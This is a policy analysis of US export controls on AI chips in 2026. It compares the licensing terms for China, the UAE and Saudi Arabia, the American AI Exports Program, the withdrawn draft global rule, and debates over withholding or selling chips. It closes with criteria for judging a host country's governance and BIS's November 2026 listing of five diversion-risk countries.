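The January 15, 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China shows what the same administration asks of a rival. Many of its conditions require the exporter to certify facts about the buyer. The exporter must give BIS the buyer's description of how it checks its customers, along with an account of the site's physical security. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must confirm that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. The buyer must also keep military users and blacklisted companies from using those models remotely. Unlike most chip controls, these terms cover the models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves.

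The laboratory that tests the chips cannot have a stake in the exporter or buyer. It picks its own sample from each batch and checks computing power, memory and connection speeds, so BIS does not have to rely on the seller's description. The test can show whether an exporter shipped a better chip than it declared, but not what the buyer will do with the chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule applies the 50 percent volume cap to the product shipped. The regulation itself applies it to total processing performance (TPP), counted from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. For a single model of chip, the two versions set the same limit. If Nvidia had sold one million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. At 15,824 TPP each, those chips would total about 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the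 cap that the AI Diffusion Rule set for each middle-tier country. The cap rises with every further American sale, so it limits China's purchases relative to American ones without limiting China's total.

The government also takes a share of the revenue. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow these sales in exchange for 25 percent. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says the rule appears to work with a 25 percent tariff, due when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. Requiring the chips to ship from the United States therefore makes both the laboratory test and the tariff possible. In March 2026 Alper and Nellis reported that the security requirements had delayed shipments and might lead China not to buy the chips at all.

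### Do the terms get stricter as trust falls?

The table sets the terms for the three countries side by side. "Not public" means that officials have referred to conditions without releasing them.

| Term | UAE (approved recipients) | Saudi Arabia | China (H200-class chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Not needed | Needed | Needed, case by case |
| Volume limit | None in the July 2026 rule | Set in each license | Half of US sales of the same chip |
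| Customer checks | Not public | Not public | Required, with a list of certain remote users |
| Site security | Not public | Not public | Exporter describes it to BIS |
| Chip testing | None published | None published | Independent US laboratory |
| Host government | Framework agreement | Assurances | Nothing required |
| Money | Investment in the United States | Investment in the United States | 25 percent tariff |

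The published duties in the table do get heavier from left to right. The table leaves out another limit on China, which still cannot buy the most advanced chips, while the Gulf states can buy Blackwells. The chips a country is allowed to buy are probably a clearer sign of American distrust than any of the duties.

On two points, however, BIS set formally easier terms for China, America's main rival, than it had offered to countries it trusted more. BIS reserves the right to confirm what exporters tell it about Chinese buyers by any method it chooses, but the China rule does not require those buyers to admit American inspectors. The 2024 data center program did require that of operators in Qatar or Vietnam. It also asked host governments for assurances, which the China rule does not, although a promise from Beijing might be worth little.

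The pattern was weaker still outside these three countries. The America First Policy Institute complained that Gulf buyers faced close scrutiny while most shipments to Malaysia, a known route for smuggling chips to China, needed no license. The Chinese company ByteDance was legally using a data center in Malaysia with 36,000 Blackwell chips. BIS did not extend the license requirement to Malaysia until November 2026. For a year and a half, how strict the terms were had depended partly on whether a country was on an old list that BIS had drawn up for other purposes.

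### The American AI Exports Program

Negotiating as intensively as the US did with the Gulf states takes a lot of officials' time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that supports export promotion, notes that the US government spent a year in intensive talks with the UAE before the May 2025 agreement. It concludes that the agencies could not repeat this in dozens of markets at once.

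The administration has a more standardized offer for other countries. Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data centers, models, applications and security measures. The Commerce Department took proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026, and promised to decide on each within 60 days. The companies it selects can get faster license decisions, diplomatic help and financing from federal lenders.

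These benefits give Washington something to trade for safeguards, but perhaps not much. The two main lenders had about $305 billion between them, according to IFP, and that money also has to cover mines, power plants and other projects. The largest American cloud companies planned to spend about $650 billion on AI in 2026 alone. A company that can finance its own data center in a country where chips need no license can ignore the program and any conditions attached to it.

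The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for deals under the program to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards" but did not specify them. IFP proposed a baseline for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to a large amount of computing power. The companies would submit a security plan, certify who will use the chips and for what, and keep the hardware at an approved location. They would also report changes of ownership and signs of diversion, keep records, and let BIS audit the site. Small orders would stay nearly free of conditions.

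IFP would ask more of high-risk destinations, meaning known smuggling routes and countries with a record of working with China's military or using technology to abuse human rights. Data centers there would have to meet FedRAMP High and Defense Department building standards, much as the AI Diffusion Rule required. The chips would need a way to verify their location, and the United States might require the host government to act against smugglers. This proposal comes closer to scaling conditions to the host country than anything in the Gulf deals, and it depends more on what a country has done than on its friendship with the United States.

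Where a country is not a close ally, IFP also prefers that an American company run the data center and sell access to it, because the operator can check customers and cut them off. For governments that worry about this arrangement, IFP suggests confidential computing, which shields a customer's data even from the operator.

CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) would scale safeguards by a company's position in the AI stack. A chip supplier would presumably carry heavier duties than the developer of a hospital scheduling app, even in the same country. The America First Policy Institute would require location verification for all controlled chips in the program and customer checks at data centers with the computing power of at least 1,000 H100s. It also wants BIS to match the level of review to the size of the export and the risk of diversion. This is fairly close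 to the principle behind Biden's rule, though the institute, which is allied with Trump, criticizes that rule for alienating allies such as Portugal.

### The draft global rule of March 2026

For a short time the Commerce Department considered turning its bargaining practice into a regulation. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country. Alper and Nellis, who saw a document setting out the plan, reported terms that grew with the size of the installation:

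- **Fewer than 1,000 chips:** Even these could need a license. To avoid one, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to use software that stops them from being linked into a larger cluster.
- **Up to 100,000 chips:** The buyer's government would have to give assurances to the United States.
- **Up to 200,000 chips:** American export control officials could also visit the site.
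- **200,000 chips or more:** The host country might have to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

The draft scaled its terms to the amount of computing power and hardly at all to the country. Close allies, which Biden's rule had largely exempted, would have needed licenses too. At the top step, a government could apparently meet the terms with either investment or security measures. Investing in a Texas data center does not make chips or model weights harder to steal from one in Europe or Asia, so investment is a poor substitute for security measures if the goal is security.

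Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent diversion and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he said its worldwide reach raised the concern that the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than security. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules and said they would formalize the approach of its Middle East agreements. It rejected any comparison with Biden's framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

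Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) described the draft and the exports program as two parts of one strategy, which combined tighter review of chips with packaged exports carrying American security standards. The department had sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason, according to Freifeld's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026). The Fudan analysis appeared 11 days later, on March 24. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) quoted an administration official as saying that the discussions had only been preliminary. The draft never had legal force, and BIS issued a narrower rule in November 2026.

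### What Washington gains and gives up by bargaining

The strongest evidence for bargaining is still G42's break with its Chinese partners. A published rule can reward companies for cutting such ties, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, but a negotiator can name the suppliers and investments that cause concern and withhold chips until the company drops them. Negotiated terms can also change with the market. Egan expected the UAE to resist strict safeguards but accept them as long as nobody else could supply the chips. She advised Washington to monitor alternative suppliers and adjust its demands.

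The investment terms have a better defense than the March draft suggests. Egan's main worry about the Gulf was that it might overtake the United States in computing power. If G42 has to build an equivalent facility in America for each one it builds at home, its expansion also adds to American capacity. A partner with billions of dollars in American data centers also has more to lose if it breaks its promises. But neither effect protects the chips in Abu Dhabi, and a government that measures its success by investment will be tempted to accept weaker safeguards from a partner that invests more.

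Critics can point to the July 2026 rule, in which BIS said it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, but gave no reason specific to the company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called on Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. These events do not prove that MGX received a favor, but BIS published no criteria that would let anyone show it had not. A published standard would have protected both the administration and the public.

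Secrecy also weakens the bargaining. Kenya or Indonesia cannot copy what the UAE did to earn its status if they do not know what it promised. Other governments can see only that the UAE is a military partner with a lot of money to invest, and most can offer neither. Governments have good reasons to keep guard schedules and network designs confidential, but those reasons do not apply to a general requirement to check customers or admit inspectors.

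Announced projects can also stall. In July 2025 Egan called a data center that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya "a successful template" for joint projects in poorer countries. By September construction had reportedly not begun, partly because too few customers wanted the computing power. IFP now cites the project as a warning against gigawatt-scale deals made for diplomatic effect.

American ownership is the condition that recurs most clearly in the 2026 rules. In the UAE, eight American companies have standing permission, and two Emirati ones have until April 2027 to become American. In the five countries BIS added in November, Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter reports the transaction. Ownership is easy to verify, and American companies are easier for Washington to punish. But a Brazilian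 cloud company that now needs a license for its H100s cannot earn the same exemption by hiring better guards or checking its customers more carefully.

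## The cases for withholding the technology and for selling it with few conditions

A data center in Abu Dhabi depends on Emirati land, power and police, even if an American company owns it and makes extensive promises to Washington about it. Some critics of the Gulf deals think no condition can make up for that. They would keep the largest clusters of chips and the most capable model weights in the United States and closely allied countries. Other critics think Washington already asks for too much and will drive away customers who would otherwise have bought American technology.

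In December 2024, after three months of interviews with companies, academics and officials in the United States and abroad, the Carnegie Endowment published a paper on this dispute. It called the two positions control and diffusion, meaning wide sales, although the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS issued a month later restricted sales. The paper traced much of the disagreement to how fast each side expects AI to have its effects. People who favor control often expect AI to upend military and economic power suddenly, within a few years, while people who favor wide sales tend to expect slower change, more like the spread of electricity.

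### The argument from physical possession

A host government can send police or soldiers into a data center on its territory, whatever agreements the owner has signed. They can seize the machines and copy any model weights stored on them. The government can also threaten to do this, or to cut off the electricity, to get what it wants from the owner. Washington could retaliate by stopping further shipments, but the host would keep what it had already taken.

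The Carnegie Endowment credits the clearest version of this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a widely read memo in June 2024. He thought AI might soon drive explosive economic growth and help people design biological weapons. A government might then value a data center more than good relations with the United States. Carnegie cites parallels such as Iran's nationalization of British oil interests in the 1950s and Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956.

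Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that undemocratic governments with large data centers "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI in them for their own ends. He ranked this danger well below the danger from China. Most of these countries have no company that develops frontier models, so they could run a captured model but not build a better one. He also saw little risk in data centers that were not very large.

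Supporters of conditions can partly answer the worry about seizure. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that an AI system running in a local data center falls behind unless its provider keeps updating it, so a government that seized one would hold an aging copy. This might deter a government that wanted a competitive AI industry, but a less patient one might seize the system for a few months of help with hacking or surveillance. The chips would also keep working for years. A better safeguard is to limit what there is to seize, since a host cannot copy weights that the developer never installed there.

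A host government could also steal the technology, which can be quieter than seizing it. The Carnegie Endowment cites the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information, and argues that this would be easier on Saudi soil. That seems right, because a government can recruit or threaten its own residents far more easily than people abroad. Carnegie also considers the Gulf friendlier to Chinese spies than America's Western allies are, with weaker programs against insider threats. But Twitter had its headquarters in San Francisco, so keeping a company's systems in America did not keep the agents out. Supporters of conditions would propose staff vetting and access logs, which an AI developer in California also needs.

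In March 2026 a third country, Iran, damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain with missiles and drones. Six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). By then Emirati officials were considering splitting their planned five-gigawatt campus into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground and with air defenses.

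The strikes are good evidence against relying heavily on computing power in the Gulf. They are weaker evidence of whether a host will keep its promises, and Iran did not gain any chips or model weights from them. Washington can require stronger buildings as a condition of access, but the operator still depends on the host's air defenses.

### The argument for building at home

Even a perfectly secure foreign data center uses chips that an American company might have wanted. Eight Senate Democrats (2025), including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, objected to the Gulf deals partly for this reason. Nvidia had warned that its Blackwell chips were backlogged until the end of 2025, so filling Saudi and Emirati orders would probably make American startups wait longer. The senators also feared that companies would move their data centers to whichever country paid most. They noted that both Gulf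 states had worked with Huawei and held joint exercises with China's military.

Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies offer their products to American businesses before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Warren counts the UAE among these countries. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the act in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

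Safety is another argument for concentrating the technology. The United States and China already have reasons to cut corners as they compete. The Carnegie Endowment explains that if American exports helped a third or fourth country reach the frontier, every developer might feel it had even less time for testing. American regulators would also have less influence over the most capable systems, because more of those systems would be running in other countries.

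Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone. About three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, but electricity is becoming a constraint. They cite an estimate that AI data centers will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Running all year, that comes to:

100 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 876 terawatt-hours

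That is about a fifth of all the electricity the United States generated in 2023. American communities are not eager to host the expansion either. In March 2026, Sanders's Senate office counted more than 100 local moratoriums on data centers and 12 states considering their own (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

Delay matters more than almost any other cost in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model. A 100-megawatt American data center that opens a year late loses about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. If American projects generally took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth among the ten countries they compared, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

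The power shortage also weakens the senators' point about scarce chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that power is his company's biggest problem. An American buyer that doesn't have the power to run a chip loses little if the chip is exported.

The Gulf is still not a good substitute. Its states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than the estimated demand from AI data centers in 2030. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would spread construction across democracies and use the Gulf only as a supplement. Their coalition includes India, which the supporters of control whom Carnegie interviewed would exclude because it is not aligned closely enough with Washington. Whether India belongs depends on whether countries are chosen by their form of government or by their foreign policy.

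### How much the advocates of withholding would still sell

Few of these critics want to end exports altogether. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised the UAE deal in a June 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and asked for firm limits. He wanted no large American cloud company to have more than 49 percent of its advanced computing power overseas, and no country without a U.S. defense treaty to host more than 10 percent of the world's computing power for training frontier models. He also wanted the training to take place in the United States and the weights to stay there.

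The last two limits are hard to reconcile, because the 10 percent cap has no purpose if all frontier training happens in America. His percentages are also surprisingly close to the 50 and 7 percent limits in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

For the exports he would allow, Moolenaar asked for nearly everything that supporters of conditions want, including location checks on chips and strict physical security. He also wanted partner countries to "choose sides" by refusing Chinese military bases and adopting export controls equivalent to American ones. His position is better understood as withholding the most sensitive work and attaching heavy conditions to the rest.

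Amodei opposes selling any chips to China, and he advises caution about building very large data centers in countries with weaker institutions and rule of law. He grants that building them there could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control the sites. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in keeping chips from China.

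A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would apply a different test, banning exports of AI computing infrastructure to any country without safeguards to make AI safe, protect workers and prevent environmental harm. The test depends on a country's laws rather than its relations with Washington, so even a treaty ally could fail it. But the bill would also halt new data centers in the United States until Congress passed similar safeguards, so it would not move construction home. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026 (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Ocasio-Cortez's House office, 2026). The Associated Press had already judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, WRTV, 2026).

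### What would count against withholding

The case for withholding the technology depends on a lead of a few years, or even months, being worth a lot. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that exposed serious cybersecurity risks, had proved that AI models are tools of "national strategic consequence". Carnegie had predicted that a stark demonstration of a new capability would make control more appealing.

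However, a model can be strategically important without giving its owner a decisive lead. Withholding it would achieve almost nothing if excluded countries obtained comparable models a few months later and lost little by waiting. The possession argument would also look weaker if a host seized a data center and could not use the chips or read the weights.

The trusted countries must also be able to build enough data centers. If American chips sat in warehouses for lack of electricity while excluded governments built large clusters with chips from other suppliers, the policy would have failed by its own standard.

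### Sales, research and the next generation of chips

Chip companies use revenue from earlier designs to pay for new ones, so a customer who buys from a foreign rival helps pay for that rival's next design. Supporters of wide sales also expect customers to stay with their early choice of supplier, because moving software and staff to another system is expensive. They think the United States has limited time to establish itself before Chinese companies can offer a complete alternative.

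NVIDIA made the argument bluntly in January 2025, when Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the AI Diffusion Rule a "regulatory morass" that would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. He complained that it covered technology already available in gaming computers. Huang (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, was more measured in *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but also that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, which would mildly limit foreign sales.

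History offers some support for selling widely. The Carnegie Endowment notes that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow. Britain tried to block exports of its textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, and advocates of wide sales say the result was mainly that British manufacturers lost foreign customers. Carnegie also observes that some of the industry's opposition to controls is self-serving, as it usually has been.

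Supporters of conditions reply that a lost sale helps a rival only if the rival can supply the buyer instead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's AI chip production at 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025, and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can also sell the chips it cannot sell to a restricted customer to another one. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would also have covered a lot of ordinary business and research.

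Amodei adds that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever America sells, so selling to it only speeds up its AI development in the meantime. This argument is persuasive about China but has little bearing on Brazil or Indonesia, which have no comparable industry to protect.

Academic critics make a version of the market argument that does not depend on Chinese chip production. In *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) argue that most customers need a model that is cheap, works in their language and runs on modest equipment, rather than the best model. Competitors can copy enough of what a frontier model does to serve these customers and release the result with open weights, so a Chinese developer could win them without exporting any chips. Muhaj and Kennedy propose mostly commercial remedies, such as better mid-range products and financing for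 buyers in poorer countries.

### Does dependence give Washington leverage?

A government whose ministries and hospitals rely on American AI has reasons not to quarrel with the United States. Supporters of wide sales therefore think the sale itself produces influence, and that a long list of conditions puts that influence at risk. Jacob Helberg, whom Trump chose in 2024 for the State Department's top economic post, warned that without such sales, countries would adopt Chinese AI built for surveillance and censorship.

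Officials in the administration that scrapped the three tiers acted on similar beliefs. Middle East Eye describes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, as the main advocate of selling advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It also cites a New York Times report that state funds from both countries had invested in a firm he helped start. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told an audience in India that American companies could build large, independent AI infrastructure for partner countries. "They build it; it's yours," he said, according to Muhaj and Kennedy.

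Kratsios offered buyers independence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they will remain dependent. The two are partly compatible, because a country that owns its data center still needs replacement chips. But operators replace AI chips and servers only every three to six years, so a government that broke its commitments could keep using the equipment it had for years. A developer or cloud provider that serves the country remotely can cut it off at once. The leverage that supporters of wide sales count on is therefore strongest with rented services, which governments worried about sovereignty like least.

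Supporters of conditions would add that if dependence on American chips makes a host willing to cooperate, Washington might as well use that leverage to ask it to check customers and admit inspectors. A seller who asks for neither may not learn where its chips went. At the December hearing, Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he said that Nvidia had developed technology to detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone.

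American voters seem to share the concern, at least about China. In a Reagan Institute survey, 64 percent wanted chip trade policy to prioritize denying China a military advantage in AI, while 24 percent preferred letting American firms sell their technology abroad, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The question was about China, so we can infer little from it about how the public would treat a buyer in Poland.

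### Buyers who cannot plan

The industry's complaint about uncertainty is more convincing. A government planning a data center needs to know whether it can still get chips in three or five years. Muhaj and Kennedy argue that the United States should treat predictability as "strategic capital", because buyers will not build critical systems around a supplier whose rules keep changing.

Events since they published in March 2026 support their argument. Within nine months the Commerce Department dropped its draft global rule, eased licensing for the UAE and imposed licensing on five other countries. CyberScoop reported the last of these changes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

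Delays can also be costly. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $178 million, or nearly 2 percent of its lifetime value. A license review that delayed a similar foreign project for as long might cost a comparable amount. It would cost much less if the review took place during construction, since chips usually arrive near the end.

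National caps or tailored deals can also strain diplomatic relations. One industry source told the Carnegie Endowment that they could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusts each country.

But uncertainty supports making conditions clear at least as much as it supports making them few. The Middle East Institute (2026) favors expanding American computing power through Gulf partnerships and wants the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements so that companies can invest with confidence. The American Security Project also wants clearer security and reporting requirements in the Gulf agreements. Muhaj and Kennedy themselves support licensing above thresholds of computing power and monitoring throughout a system's life, which puts them closer on this point to the defenders of a published scale than to Nvidia.

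### How soon AI matters and who else can sell it

Selling with few conditions makes sense if buyers put off by strict terms will soon have another supplier. That premise is wrong for chips if Chinese production stays at 1 or 2 percent of America's and buyers keep accepting strict American terms. It could still hold for models, which cost far less to distribute.

The case also depends on AI changing the balance of power slowly. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls the competition a diffusion marathon rather than a sprint, meaning that the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the first to reach a breakthrough. The scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe found that earlier general-purpose technologies had broad, delayed effects on national power. If a model gave its first owner a sudden military advantage, that would be strong evidence against applying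 this pattern to AI.

Even if advocates of wide sales are right about the economy as a whole, they could be wrong about a single dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in other countries' computer systems.

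## How a host country's governance can be assessed

Anyone who wants neither to sell American AI to every country nor to withhold it from most of them needs a way to tell countries apart. "Governance" is too broad a category for this, because a country can be good at catching smugglers and still jail journalists, or have honest courts and a customs service that rarely inspects shipments.

### Five criteria

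An assessor could measure at least five things, each of which bears mainly on a different kind of harm.

| Criterion | Harm it mainly bears on | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control enforcement | Diversion of chips | Customs inspections, prosecutions, records of who holds imported chips |
| Political alignment | Sharing technology with a rival of the United States | Defense agreements, military and intelligence ties with China |
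| Rule of law and human rights | Seizure of a data center, surveillance, repression | Independence of courts, legal limits on the police, treatment of dissidents |
| Security of data centers and personnel | Theft of chips or model weights | Site inspections, staff vetting, simulated break-ins |
| Capacity to supervise AI systems | Accidents and misuse that nobody notices or stops | A regulator with legal powers, a body that can test models, a duty to report incidents |

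Political alignment is the factor easiest to confuse with the others. A military partner that shares Washington's enemies may have no court that could stop its police from entering a data center, while a democracy that trades heavily with China may have several courts that could.

Site security depends partly on the operator, which can bring its own guards and cybersecurity to a badly governed country. It still relies on local police, and on local courts to punish thieves.

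The criteria for assessing a host country's governance depend on the risk in question. How the country holds elections is relevant to the risk that its government might one day take over the data center, but largely irrelevant to the risk of smuggling.

### What US rules have used

Much of the EAR's sorting of countries starts from their membership in export-control regimes. Country Groups A:1 to A:4 correspond to four regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. BIS leaves some regime members out of the corresponding country groups. Footnotes in the Federal Register show that it excludes Russia from the Wassenaar, missile and nuclear groups, and China and Belarus from the nuclear group.

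Membership in the four multilateral export-control regimes is easy to check and is some evidence that a government has export-control laws. But a government can be left out for political reasons. The regimes admit new members by consensus, which has let China keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for years. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, belongs to none of the four because few governments recognize it as a state.

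US arms embargoes determine which countries are in Country Group D:5, so a country's human rights record can indirectly affect the chip terms its companies face. The United States stopped selling arms to China after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. It put Cambodia under embargo in December 2021 over corruption, rights abuses and the Chinese military's influence there. When the State Department lifts an embargo, the country's companies no longer face the strictest chip terms, even if no one has examined its customs service or data centers.

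The October 2023 chip rule introduced diversion risk as a criterion. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* describes the added countries as ones BIS had determined to pose "potential national security and diversion risks". But BIS chose them from the existing Group D lists, which it had not designed for AI.

BIS has mostly judged physical security one recipient at a time. Under the January 2026 rule on chips for China, the exporter must certify that "the recipient has demonstrated sufficient security procedures" (Federal Register, 2026). A well-guarded building in almost any country can meet that standard.

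### Human rights in license review

The EAR also contain a human rights test for individual licenses. BIS requires licenses for police and detention equipment, and Clifford Chance's *A New Tool in Combatting Human Rights Abuses* (2020) gives biometric computers as an example. Until October 2020, BIS applied the test largely to the country. It generally favored applications for this equipment unless there was civil disorder in the region or evidence that the importing government might have violated internationally recognized rights, according to Steptoe's *New Human Rights Licensing Policy Under US Export Controls*.

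In October 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* widened the human rights test so that reviewers could consider abuses by individuals and organizations as well as governments. It also extended human rights review to items that need a license for other reasons, except those controlled because they are in short supply, if the recipient could use the item specifically to violate or abuse human rights. ArentFox Schiff's *Human Rights Now Part of US Export Licensing Review* identified telecommunications, information security and sensors as the main targets. AI chips were not among them, but the amendment's wording is broad enough to cover a chip that needs a license.

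The policy still appears to be in force as of December 2026. CustomsMobile's *Crime control and detection* shows that in February 2026 the regulation's stated purpose was still to help "promote the observance of human rights". In April, the *Control Policy* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered implements of torture and devices for intercepting communications. BIS mentioned no repeal in its summaries of the July and November 2026 rules.

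The policy's effect on chip sales is hard to establish. The same data center can run a bank's customer service and a police force's face recognition, so an official would struggle to show that a particular shipment would serve repression. The policy lets reviewers consider rights but does not fix how much weight to give them. License applications are confidential by law, so outsiders cannot count how many failed on rights grounds.

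The test also needs an application to apply to. If BIS waives the license, nobody conducts the review.

### Why BIS promoted the UAE

The UAE's promotion in July 2026 opened License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization to Emirati government agencies, among others. The exception covers some items that the United States controls for crime control reasons, so an Emirati ministry can buy some of these items without a license application, in which an American official would have considered human rights.

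Most of the reasons BIS gave in the Federal Register concern political alignment and money. These may justify a diplomatic reward, but they are not evidence that chips in Abu Dhabi are safe. BIS credited the UAE with a "key role" in advancing American interests during Operation Epic Fury, a recent American military operation. It also called the country the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion.

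The reasons about enforcement are more relevant. BIS called the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling trade in sensitive goods. It keeps an Export Control Officer in the country, who works with local authorities to stop smugglers from using the UAE's ports and airports. But BIS gave no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions, and a country can lead a weak region without enforcing its controls well. BIS also kept the chip license requirement for every buyer in the UAE that was not on its approved list, which suggests that it did not fully trust Emirati enforcement.

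BIS did not discuss the independence of Emirati courts, the treatment of dissidents, the vetting of data center staff or the country's ability to supervise AI. It also did not cite membership of an export-control regime. The country table marks the UAE under A:5 but under none of the four regimes. India, by comparison, entered A:5 in 2018 after joining three of the four.

Officials may have weighed some of this in private. BIS published a more useful test for companies that ask to use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception. It will consider their "compliance capabilities and track record", and it could have described the country's record in the same terms.

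### Why BIS singled out five countries in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A few pages later, it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different standards, because a risk can be higher than normal and still be small enough to accept.

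The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security advisor. It is unclear who made the original assessment. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. BIS is the agency with export control officers abroad, so the evidence on diversion probably comes largely from it.

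The choice of the four Southeast Asian countries is fairly easy to understand, because exporters had been able to ship advanced chips to all of them without a license and the region was already a known route to China. CyberScoop cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) says Megaspeed is based in Singapore and under investigation, but that BIS did not name it as the reason for the rule.

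Some of the best evidence for listing Malaysia came from its own government. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government was investigating alleged re-exports when the rule came out. Two weeks later, CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying chips. Without knowing who has the chips, the government cannot detect when they leave the country.

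Days before the rule appeared, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) described joint efforts by Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. Malaysia and Singapore were listed anyway, which suggests that BIS was judging results more than effort. Effort may still count in future penalties, because BIS threatened import restrictions and a lower export-control status for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule.

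Brazil's listing is harder to explain. It is the only Latin American country on the list (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*). In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, Queiroz (2026) objected that BIS identified no Brazilian company and no case of diversion in Brazil, and called the listing preventive. He warned that a national laboratory's supercomputer project, worth about 1 billion reais, could now need American permission.

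The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives as the most likely explanation a project at the port of Pecém, where a data center is under construction for TikTok, whose parent, ByteDance, is Chinese. According to C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026), the measure aims to keep Chinese companies from training models on advanced chips, which fits that explanation. However, a Chinese company openly using a data center in Brazil is not smuggling. BIS also exempted social media companies' recommendation systems from its new limits on renting out computing power, so TikTok's main business seems an odd target.

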